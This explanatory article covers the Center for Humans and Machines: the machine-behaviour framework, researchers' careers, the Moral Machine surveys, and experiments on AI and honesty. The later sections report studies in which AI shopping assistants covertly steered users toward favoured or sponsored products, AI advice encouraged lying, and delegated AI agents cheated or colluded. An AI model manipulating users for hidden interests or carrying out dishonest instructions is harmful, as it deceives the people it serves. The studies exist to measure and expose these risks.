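# Researchers of the Center for Humans and Machines: their work and later careers

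## Who are these researchers, and where did they go?

The Center for Humans and Machines is a department of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan directs it. Its members study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave and how people behave when interacting with them, a subject they call machine behaviour.

Seven researchers have had very different kinds of ties to the center. Edmond Awad built the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an accident, and the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon works on the same moral problems. Nils Köbis and Ivan Soraperra study dishonesty, including how it changes when people hand tasks to AI. Levin Brinkmann and Anne-Marie Nussberger work on machine culture, meaning culture that machines pass on or create. Manuel Cebrian studied how large numbers of people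 organise themselves through social media.

### A science modelled on the study of animals

The field got its name and its plan from *Machine behaviour*, a review article in *Nature* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), which defined it as "the scientific study of behaviour exhibited by intelligent machines". Bonnefon was one of the 23 people who signed the article. The group included computer scientists, economists, an anthropologist and a biologist who studies animal groups. "Machine" here covers a simple rule for buying and selling shares as well as a driverless car.

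In 2019, Rahwan and colleagues argued that most of the people studying the behaviour of AI systems were the people who had built them. Builders mainly want to know whether a system does its job, such as recognising a face, driving in the rain or winning a game. A benchmark score measures this well and helps engineers improve the system, but it doesn't show how a news-ranking algorithm affects public opinion or how a matching algorithm affects marriage. Engineers also rarely have training in experimental design, sampling or causal inference. Behavioural scientists have that training, but they often cannot judge whether an AI technique suits a particular problem. Rahwan and colleagues therefore called for the two groups to work together.

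The argument is stronger because companies keep their code and training data private, so outsiders can often see only a system's inputs and outputs. Even access to the code would not be enough to explain the system's behaviour. A few lines can specify how to train a model whose inner workings nobody can read, and the model's behaviour then depends on surroundings that the code does not describe. Researchers can instead study the system as they would an animal, by changing the conditions, observing what it does and counting the results. The article therefore treats randomised experiments, observational inference and population statistics as central to the field.

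"Outside" means outside the engineer's way of asking questions, not necessarily outside the industry, since three of the signatories worked at Microsoft, Facebook and Google. The article surveys existing studies of biased algorithms, trading programs and online bots, and reports no experiment of its own. It added a common framework for work scattered across disciplines.

That framework comes from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen held that a full explanation of any behaviour has to answer four questions, about its mechanism, development, function and evolution. A bird, for example, sings both because it learned to and because its ancestors' history favoured singing. Rahwan and colleagues applied the four questions to machines, and their remarks on driverless cars show how.

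- *Mechanism* is what produces the behaviour on the spot. A car changes lanes because of its driving algorithm, but also because of how finely its sensors resolve the road and how accurately it steers.
- *Development* is how the individual machine came by the behaviour. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data and later send out upgrades. Some systems also learn from their own experience, as when a trading program picks up odd short-term tactics from the market's response.
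- *Function* is what the behaviour does for the people who build, buy or use the machine, and so why it spreads or dies out. Without regulation, a car that does not put its own passengers first may sell badly, and there will be fewer such cars.
- *Evolution* is the longer history that shaped the behaviour. Developers reuse old code and old designs, so early choices constrain later machines. If companies share software for detecting objects, its habits spread through the industry.

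Mechanism and development explain how a machine does something, while function and evolution explain why such machines exist. According to the article, computer scientists had made substantial progress on the "how" questions but paid less attention to the "why" questions, which also involve companies, laws and markets. For example, a social media site that does not maximise the time people spend on it may lose to one that does, whatever its engineers think of the consequences.

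The main limit of the analogy, which the article acknowledges, is that machines don't inherit traits the way animals do. Most animals inherit from two parents in a single event, whereas software has a designer with a goal in mind. One update can change millions of cars overnight, and a patent or privacy law can stop a trait from spreading. "Evolution" is therefore a looser term for machines than for animals. It is a reminder to look at history and incentives, but it doesn't provide a tested theory of natural selection for machines.

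Researchers can ask any of the four questions at three scales. At the smallest, they study individual machines, either by following one system through different conditions or by putting different systems into the same condition, such as placing identical advertisements on several platforms and comparing who sees them. At the next scale, they study groups of machines. Trading programs, for example, react to one another faster than any human trader can, and together they have caused sudden market crashes that nobody intended. At the third scale, they study mixed groups, in which people and machines influence each other. Rahwan and colleagues counted these mixed systems among the hardest and most important to study, and most of the seven researchers' work on AI is about them.

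The center has since broadened the definition of machine behaviour. In *Humans and Machines*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives equal weight to how intelligent machines behave and how people perceive that behaviour and adjust their own. By this definition, a survey about what a driverless car ought to do counts as research on machine behaviour, even though it doesn't observe any machines. Someone who took the 2019 definition literally might call it moral psychology.

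### From MIT to Berlin

On 16 April 2019 the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced in *New Director* (2019) that Rahwan would move to Germany to head a new center, after four years running a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Eight days later, Rahwan and colleagues published *Machine behaviour*. Rahwan told the institute that his research needed a dialogue between computer science and the social and behavioural sciences. The institute had studied human development and education since 1963, so it could supply the social and behavioural side.

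The center opened in July 2019. It hires computer and data scientists to build systems and measuring tools, social and cognitive scientists to design experiments, and people from physics and statistics to model the results. It describes itself as neither a computer science department nor a behavioural science department, and it publishes mainly outside computer science conferences and journals.

Some of the work the center is known for was done before it opened. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development included research that members had done at MIT in its report on 2019 to 2023. On the center's home page, the institute presents seven papers as canonical, and at least two of them, the Moral Machine experiment and the 2019 article, predate the opening. The researchers are more accurately described as a group that moved from MIT to Berlin and grew there than as a school that began in Berlin.

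### Seven careers

| Researcher | Discipline | Tie to the center | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmond Awad | Computing and engineering | Postdoc at MIT, 2017–2019; then visiting and associate researcher in Berlin | Senior lecturer, University of Exeter |
| Jean-François Bonnefon | Cognitive psychology | Co-author; sabbatical at MIT, 2018–2019 | Department director, Toulouse School of Economics, since 2024 |
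| Nils Köbis | Social psychology | Staff researcher until 2023; affiliated since | Professor, University of Duisburg-Essen (April 2026) |
| Ivan Soraperra | Experimental economics | Staff researcher, on the team list for 2020–2023 | At the center (July 2026); no later post confirmed |
| Levin Brinkmann | Physics, computational social science | Predoctoral fellow in 2023, then research scientist | Research scientist at the institute (September 2026) |
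| Anne-Marie Nussberger | Psychology and economics | Postdoc from June 2021 | Associate research scientist at the center (2026); no later post confirmed |
| Manuel Cebrian | Computer science | Research group leader until June 2022 | Senior scientist, Spanish National Research Council (to 2026) |

Of these researchers, only Köbis and Cebrian are alumni in the full sense, because both held staff positions in Berlin and left for jobs elsewhere.

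Köbis came from research on corruption. He earned his doctorate in social psychology at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and then worked as a postdoc in experimental economics at the University of Amsterdam. According to *Nils Köbis researches the influence of AI on ethical behavior*, a notice from the university alliance UA Ruhr, he started at the center in Berlin as a postdoc in 2016. That cannot be right, because the center did not exist until 2019. The notice's later dates are plausible: research scientist from 2021, senior research scientist from 2022, and professor at Duisburg-Essen from 2023. His chair, "Human Understanding of Algorithms and Machines", belongs to RC Trust, a joint research center for trustworthy data science. RC Trust's *Prof. Dr. Nils Köbis* lists him as still an affiliated researcher in Berlin. In *Understanding anti corruption in the age of AI* (2026), RC Trust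 announced that a new postdoc had joined his group on 15 April 2026.

Cebrian belonged to the MIT group and helped set up the center. He led its Digital Mobilization Research Group, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Manuel Cebrian elected member of the Spanish Advisory Board for Artificial Intelligence*. That board advises the Spanish government on its national AI strategy. In June 2022 he moved to the statistics department at Carlos III University of Madrid, and he later won a post at the Spanish National Research Council. He died on 31 March 2026, according to Online Tribute's *Manuel Cebrian* (2026).

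Awad and Bonnefon differ in that other institutions employed them throughout. Awad trained in informatics and engineering in Syria and the United Arab Emirates and led the development of the Moral Machine in 2016. He then spent two years as a postdoc at the MIT Media Lab, when Rahwan's laboratory was at MIT (MIT Media Lab, *Edmond Awad*), before moving to Exeter. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Research Team 2020-2022/23* (2023) lists him as both a visiting researcher and an associate research scientist, with Exeter as his employer in both entries. The Uehiro Oxford Institute, an ethics institute where he is also a research associate, gives his main post as senior lecturer in economics and data science at Exeter. The Uehiro Centre had earlier hosted him on a secondment due to end in May 2025.

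Bonnefon is best described as a long-standing co-author. He does not appear in any capacity on the center's team list for 2020 to 2023. He works in Toulouse for the CNRS, the French national research organisation. His closest institutional link to Rahwan's group was a sabbatical at MIT, which the Toulouse School of Economics' *Jean-François Bonnefon* dates to 2018–2019. In September 2024 the school announced his appointment as director of its Social and Behavioral Sciences Department and of the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse (*Jean-François Bonnefon*, 2024). According to the school's biography of him, he has also chaired a European Commission expert group on the ethics of driverless vehicles.

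The other three may not have left, and Brinkmann certainly stayed. He earned a master's degree in physics at Göttingen in 2014 and worked for several years as a data scientist in fashion and advertising before joining the center as a predoctoral fellow of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. He did his doctoral research there and received his doctorate from the Technical University of Berlin, according to Silbersalz Festival's *Dr. Levin Brinkmann*. *Levin Brinkmann*, a profile from metaLAB, the Harvard group where he is an affiliate, still lists his main post as research scientist at the Max Planck institute.

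Soraperra is an experimental economist who has published on cheating, bribery and how people avoid inconvenient knowledge. RePEc's *Ivan Soraperra*, an entry in a public register of economists, and the Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* both list the center as his only affiliation. This is fair evidence that he is still in Berlin, but not proof, because economists maintain their own entries in such registers and sometimes forget to update them.

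Nussberger's current employer is the least clear. She studied psychology and economics at Heidelberg, wrote a doctoral thesis at Oxford on how people make social decisions under uncertainty, and came to Berlin in June 2021. Her profile page at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Nussberger, Anne-Marie*, gives her title as "Associate Research Scientist" at the top, but the curriculum vitae further down lists her as a postdoctoral fellow. In September 2023 the institute gave the first title to four people who all had jobs at other universities, so she may have moved on as well. But *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), on which she is one of three equal lead authors, listed the center as her only affiliation in June 2025. Her employer since then is unconfirmed.

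### Others who took the subject elsewhere

Some researchers outside the seven are clearer cases of staff who kept studying machine behaviour after leaving. Alicia von Schenk and Victor Klockmann, both postdocs at the center, went to the University of Würzburg in September 2022 and kept an associate title in Berlin. Von Schenk's junior professorship at Würzburg is in applied microeconomics with a focus on human-machine interaction. Tobias Werner, who works on the economics of AI, was still a postdoc in Berlin in September 2023 and is now a lecturer at the University of Southampton. Inho Hong became an assistant professor at Chonnam National University in South Korea in March 2023. Niccolò Pescetelli had left for the New Jersey Institute of Technology by September 2021.

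Several of them have described how the center helped them. Hong valued the freedom to choose his problems and credits his time there with getting him a faculty job. Werner calls it "a pivotal step in my academic career". Von Schenk mentions learning methods from other disciplines, and Köbis mentions gaining technical skills and help towards his professorship. A senior lecturer at Exeter, evidently Awad, thanks Rahwan for his mentorship but does not mention the center.

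The Max Planck Institute for Human Development published these memories on its recruitment page, so they also serve as advertisements, and all five writers hold university teaching posts. The wider group of former staff is more mixed. According to the institute's staff list, fifteen people had left the center by September 2023. Eight had gone to universities, one to Germany's public health institute, one to a small German company and one to the online fashion retailer ASOS. The list gives no destination for the other four.

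## What do people want machines to do?

Engineers program a driverless car before it gets into an accident, so somebody has to decide in advance whom it should protect when it cannot protect everyone. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans about that decision in six online surveys of 182 to 451 people each. *Science* published the results in 2016.

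In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval of the sacrifice depended on how many pedestrians it would save, and in the second survey it was only 23% when the sacrifice would save one. When participants imagined a relative in the car with them, they rated the sacrifice lower than when they imagined riding alone, but still above the midpoint of the scale.

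Participants approved of self-sacrificing cars more than they wanted to buy one. They rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave the self-sacrificing car a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for other people to have, and 33 as a car they would buy.

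This is a social dilemma because each person would like everyone else to own the self-sacrificing car. The usual solution is a law that binds everyone, as with compulsory vaccination, but participants didn't want the law either. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that if driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, such a law could cause more deaths by deterring buyers than it would prevent in rare dilemmas.

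That argument holds only if the gap between 59 and 21 carries over to real purchases, and nobody could buy such a car in 2015. The participants were paid volunteers on an online job site and did not represent the country. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last. The direction of the gap is better supported than its size, because people preferred the protective car for themselves in more than one survey.

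### How the Moral Machine works

Ordinary surveys can vary only a few things at once, because each new feature multiplies the number of cases to test. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) avoided this limit by collecting decisions through a popular website. They analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

A visitor sees two pictures of a car whose brakes have failed. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills another. Each group has up to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer and moves on to the next dilemma.

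A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six features, two dilemmas for each:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- high or low social status

In each of these dilemmas the software also sets three other features at random: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The thirteenth dilemma is completely random. The nine features have about 26 million possible combinations, so visitors rarely see the same dilemma twice.

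To find out how much each feature mattered, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a method that varies several features of a choice at random and estimates how much each one sways the decision. Age makes a simple example. Suppose visitors judge 200 dilemmas that set a younger group against an older one, and they spare the younger group 149 times and the older group 51 times. Then:

- share of younger groups spared: 149 / 200 = 74.5%
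- share of older groups spared: 51 / 200 = 25.5%
- effect of age: 74.5% − 25.5% = 49 percentage points, or 0.49

The real effect of age was also 0.49. An effect of 0 would mean age made no difference, and 1 would mean visitors always spared the young. The effect for staying on course rather than swerving was only 0.06, or a split of about 53 to 47.

The researchers could leave the other features out of the calculation because the software assigned them at random. Across many dilemmas, the younger group was in the car about as often as the older group, so a preference for saving passengers could not be mistaken for a preference for saving the young. Where the design made some combinations more common, the researchers reweighted the data to correct for this.

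Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who crossed legally, and weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to let the car stay on course. This ranking depends partly on the study's design. The analysis covered dilemmas that set young against old, but not young against young. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues estimated that giving equal weight to dilemmas of the second kind, where both sides are alike, would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species, and increase the effects of swerving, riding in the car and crossing legally.

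The researchers then calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped countries with similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Respondents in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers, and those in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

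These results conflict with official policy most sharply over age. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed that driverless cars should not distinguish between people by personal features, including age. Awad and colleagues argued that a government with such a rule must be ready to explain it and to face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children, but they did not ask Germany to drop the rule.

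### Would people rather treat everyone equally?

While judging the dilemmas, visitors could not indicate that a feature should not count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this format had made people appear to favor unequal treatment. They surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to choose which group a car should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did. On gender, 87.7% of people who had to choose saved women, but 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment. In a later survey, 89.9% preferred a car that ignored age, gender and status to one that took them into account.

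Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had contributed to the support for equality. The first two options contained the word "kill", while the third referred only to treating lives equally. One could just as accurately describe the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second survey, support for equality dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained very high on some, including 92.6% for gender.

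The reply also included unpublished data. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could move a slider for each feature to show how much it ought to matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common choice for gender, fitness, whether the car swerved and whether the characters were passengers. It was also the most common choice for social status, although the same people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. Answers leaned clearly to one side for species, number of lives, age and obeying the law.

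The two camps disagree less than they first appear to. Both sets of data suggest that people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, and to save more lives rather than fewer. Even on obeying the law, 53.1% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second survey wanted cars to spare the law-abiding. The main remaining disagreement is about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and the elderly treated equally, while the slider users leaned towards the young. The slider results don't settle this, because each slider started at a preference estimated from the user's answers to the dilemmas, which may have pulled the final answer towards that estimate.

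The Moral Machine's visitors were also self-selected. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education, and only the preference for pedestrians changed much. This suggests that the imbalance in those four traits had little effect on most of the American results, but the reweighting assumes that a 60-year-old woman who visited the site thinks like one who didn't. The researchers made no such correction for the other 129 countries.

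Even a perfect sample of the public could not show what a car ought to do. Bigman and Gray asked what would have happened if the website had made users choose between saving Black people and saving white people. The results might well have revealed racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars. Awad and colleagues agree that public preferences need not be the main thing that determines policy, but they argue for measuring them because people will not buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. Regulators therefore have good reason to learn what the public thinks, whether or not the public is right.

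### From trolleys to embryos

Awad has since applied the method well beyond cars. The Moral Machine also had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone acts. In Switch, a man can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. In Loop, he can also divert it, but it will stop only if it hits the one worker. In Footbridge, he can stop it by pushing a large man into its path.

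*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) compared the answers of 70,000 people. Averaged over the countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, which suggests it comes from something basic in how people think rather than local custom.

People did accept the sacrifice more often in countries with high relational mobility, where it is easy to find new friends and partners (the correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67). Awad and colleagues suggested that this is because people distrust anyone who would sacrifice one person for five, and losing friends is worse where they are hard to replace. But the evidence for that distrust came only from Western countries, where relational mobility is high. The sample was again lopsided, with young, college-educated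 men making up about a third of it.

In 2022 Awad and several co-authors proposed a wider programme called computational ethics. Researchers would write moral principles in a form that a computer can apply, compare the results with people's considered judgements, and adjust the principles and judgements until they agree. Survey results would have less authority than votes, because a principle could also count against a popular judgement.

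Awad's newer websites keep the format of the Moral Machine. Last Haven, launched in May 2025, is about trade-offs between the habitats of endangered species and benefits to humans, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026). Tinker Tots, announced in April 2025 in NUS Medicine's *Tinker Tots* (2025), is about choosing embryos in fertility treatment. Players choose between embryos with different chances of, say, heart disease, schizophrenia, a high IQ or musical talent. They then see a summary of their own choices and other people's, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Tinker Tots*.

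A related experiment avoided relying on such volunteers. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, recruited 1,467 Americans to match the national population and split them into two groups. One group said which attributes they would test embryos for. The other received the test results and had to pick an embryo. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* gives the figures:

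| Attribute | Would test for it | Drop in the chance of picking an embryo with a raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

On average, people were keener to test for heart disease and vision impairment than for low IQ and antisocial behaviour. Once they had the information, they gave antisocial behaviour and low IQ nearly as much weight as heart disease and far more than vision impairment. A sample of 623 people in China showed a similar pattern. Bigman and Gray had found the same kind of gap between what people endorse in general and what they pick when they have to choose, and the researchers built this distinction into their study.

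The choices were hypothetical, and within a family, genetic tests predict traits such as cognitive ability much less well than the scenarios implied. On the other hand, the journal had accepted the design and hypotheses before anyone collected data, and the team reported that two of its seven hypotheses failed.

### Experiments on technology that does not exist yet

Bonnefon took his work on the car dilemmas into policy by chairing a European Commission expert group, whose 2020 report made recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, who conducted the 2016 surveys, write in *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) that behavioural studies of driverless cars have informed policy recommendations and later legislation. They are judging their own work, and they concede that such influence is hard to assess because companies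 and sometimes policymakers do not reveal how they use behavioural research.

The article mainly defends a method that Rahwan and colleagues call "science fiction science". They propose to simulate a future technology, assign people at random to different versions of it, and measure what those people think and do. Their reason is that a new technology is easiest to steer early on, when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects of social media were clear, the habits and business models built around it were hard to change. Rahwan and colleagues count their own car studies as early examples of the method.

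They name three ways it can go wrong. People today may be bad at imagining how they would act as users. The real technology may turn out differently. Twenty years ago, for example, researchers asked people how they felt about enhancing their minds with nanotechnology, which then developed in other directions. Society may also change in the meantime, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. Virtual reality, mock apps and actors who secretly control a robot can make a simulation more lifelike, but they mostly help with the first problem.

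For the other two, Rahwan and colleagues recommend choosing a technology that exists at least as a small prototype, will show its effects quickly, and will not transform everything at once. They would run an experiment on a narrow use of AI such as medical triage, but not on AI's most sweeping effects on civilisation. By these standards, the driverless car was a good choice. Prototypes were already on public roads in 2015, and by 2024 the company Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco.

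The dilemmas were less realistic, because Moral Machine visitors knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, whereas a real car has to work with probabilities. Rahwan and colleagues also warn that precise numbers can mislead policymakers about how much anyone knows. The age effect of 0.49, for example, has a standard error of 0.0008, but that measures only the noise in the clicks and doesn't show how people will react when a real car kills someone.

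### Explanation or accuracy?

People may also want to know why a machine made its decision. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people who were not AI experts. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was that they could understand the AI in each of 20 uses, even if it was accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photos. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided by itself and AI that only advised a person.

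Studies with representative samples found nearly identical averages in the United States (3.70, 258 people) and Britain (3.68, 246 people). A further experiment with 84 people varied the stakes and the scarcity of what the AI was handing out, such as vaccines or standby seats. Participants considered explanations more important when the stakes were higher or supply was more limited.

In the last two studies, unlike the earlier ones, participants had to choose between explanation and accuracy, and they gave up explanation for more accurate decisions. They did so most when the stakes were high and resources scarce, the same conditions in which they had most wanted explanations. Nussberger and colleagues warn that such attitudes could help opaque systems spread into decisions with serious ethical consequences.

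People who have more time to think may answer differently. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors also put accuracy first in healthcare, but in other areas they valued explanation at least as much as accuracy. The evidence is thin, with only 36 jurors and four scenarios, but it is a reason not to conclude from the survey that the public will generally give up explanations for accuracy.

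### Putting the dilemmas to language models

Other research groups now use the same dilemmas to test large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to answer in ordinary language. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapts the 2016 car scenarios and asks models to answer as a passenger or about other passengers, including relatives and co-workers. Researchers can then check whether a model shares the human tendency to praise one kind of car but buy another.

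*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models more closely match the human preferences from the Moral Machine. The improvement follows a power law, so each doubling in size closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. The improvement persists after controlling for the model's family and whether it is a reasoning model.

Closer agreement with human preferences does not make a model's judgement better. In the Moral Machine data, people favoured executives over homeless people, a preference that visitors rejected when they could set the sliders themselves. A model that matched the data perfectly would copy that bias.

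## Does AI make people less honest?

In 2021 Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan reviewed the evidence on whether AI leads people to break ethical rules. They described four roles in which a machine, like a person, can be a bad influence:

- *Role model.* An online trader may imitate manipulative tactics without knowing that a program is behind them.
- *Adviser.* Software that analyses sales calls may find that deceiving customers pays, and recommend it.
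- *Partner.* A student and a text generator produce a fake essay together.
- *Delegate.* A shop owner hands pricing to an algorithm, which ends up colluding with competitors' algorithms although nobody told it to.

The evidence was uneven. Adults seemed less inclined to copy machines than to copy people, but AI advice seemed about as corrupting as human advice. The three authors worried most about AI partners and delegates, because both let people profit from wrongdoing and still feel good about themselves. They admitted that much of this was speculation in the case of partners. Their later experiments have tested AI advisers and delegates.

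### Bad advice works, whoever writes it

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues measured the effect of advice with the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty. People roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so a higher group average is a sign of cheating.

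The researchers first paid 367 people to write advice that encouraged either honest reporting or reporting a six. They trained GPT-J, an early open language model, on these texts so that it produced similar ones. Then 1,817 other people read one piece of advice, or none, and reported a roll worth between £0.50 and £3. One in ten received the money. Without advice, the average report was 3.99. With advice from an undisclosed source, the averages were:

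| Advice encouraged | Written by AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 4.01 | 3.93 |
| Dishonesty | 4.60 | 4.59 |

People lied more after reading advice to lie, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. This was true whether a person or an AI had written the advice. Telling readers that an AI had written the dishonest advice made no difference (4.62), which is a problem for policymakers because disclosure is one of the most popular remedies for the risks of AI. The dishonest advice may have worked by giving people an excuse, since those who read it rated overreporting as more common and more acceptable than those who read honest advice did.

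The researchers had filtered the AI and human advice for clarity and grammar, so the experiment compared well-written advice from both. The source may also matter more for generosity than for lying. In *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), which used games about cooperating and sharing money, players were more generous after human advice than after AI advice.

Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether advice also works as an excuse in other people's eyes. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, evaluators could pay to punish real decision-makers, who had received selfish or generous advice from an AI or a person, or no advice at all. Evaluators punished selfish people less if the advice had been selfish, and more if they had ignored generous advice. They held selfish people more responsible for following an AI than for following a person, but punished both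 about equally.

### When the adviser works for the seller

A shopping assistant can give advice that serves the shop. For *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in Britain chat for ten minutes with an assistant built on GPT-4 and then choose between two novels by Haruki Murakami. The researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions to favour *Norwegian Wood* with some participants and *Kafka on the Shore* with the others. It was to stress the favoured book's strengths and play down its weaknesses, but not to lie.

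People were about 36 percentage points more likely to choose a book when the assistant favoured it than when the assistant favoured the other book, so switching the favoured book would have changed the choice of roughly one person in three. About 39% did not notice the steering, although everyone's instructions said that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The steering also worked on people who noticed it.

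Nobody in Werner and colleagues' experiment bought a book, and the researchers had picked two similar novels so that few participants would start with a strong preference. People who know what they want may be harder to steer. But *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a large effect in a more realistic online shop, with 2,012 people and five newer models. A fifth of the products were sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade shoppers, 61.2% chose a sponsored product, compared with 22.4% when the shop placed those products in ordinary search results. Only 22.3% of the shoppers whom the chatbot tried to persuade perceived any bias. Labelling products as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect, much as disclosure had failed in the die-roll experiment.

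### Machines that call people liars

Lying is easier to get away with when people hesitate to accuse each other. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, including Köbis and Bonnefon, studied how software that judges whether a statement is true affects that hesitation. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus for a convincing lie. They trained a language model to tell the two apart, then had 2,040 other people judge one statement each. A correct judgement earned £0.50, and an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

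Judges without the algorithm accused only 19% of writers, although they knew that half of the statements were lies. They were right 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The algorithm was right 67% of the time, but it also flagged far more statements. For 1,000 statements, half of them false, the study's rates imply roughly these numbers:

| | Lies called lies | True statements called lies |
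|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78 | 114 |
| Algorithm alone | 404 | 235 |

The more accurate judge would therefore make about twice as many false accusations. How much this matters depends on whether people follow its verdicts. When judges could buy the verdict for five pence, 31% did, and most of them followed it. Only 40% of judges who received it without asking followed it, according to the German science news service idw.

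The buyers did not seem to be unusually suspicious. In another group, the researchers let judges request a verdict and then withheld it, and those who had asked for one were not significantly readier to accuse. This suggests that seeing the verdict is what made buyers accuse more. Since only a minority wanted it, the tool might change habits slowly at first, but it would remove a reluctance to accuse that currently protects honest people as well as liars.

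### Delegating a lie

The group's most prominent work on honesty is *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature* paper reporting 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. The Rahwan named here is Zoe Rahwan, a behavioural scientist at the same institute. Iyad Rahwan and Bonnefon supervised the work.

The experiments separate the principal, who gives the instructions, from the agent, who carries them out. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate this to a simple program through one of three interfaces. With explicit rules, they stated which number to report for each side of the die, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to write something like "if 1, report 6". With training data, they chose a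 set of example reports that was honest, partly dishonest or always six. With a goal, they set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By explicit rules | about 75% |
| By choosing training data | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's wish to see themselves as honest, which leads many to turn down easy money. Writing a rule that turns a one into a six makes the lie hard to ignore, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about how the machine will make the money.

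A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose between delegating and reporting for themselves. Those who delegated were again less honest when the interface was vaguer, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first experiment. About half of the participants delegated whichever interface they had, although the team had expected the vaguer ones to attract more people.

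The 15% figure partly reflects the design of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the choices were not random, since between a third and a half of those who cheated chose maximum profit, compared with the one in six expected by chance. The differences also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories, and renaming the ends of the dial did not change the result. There is good evidence that vague goals increase cheating, but the size of the increase would probably differ with another dial.

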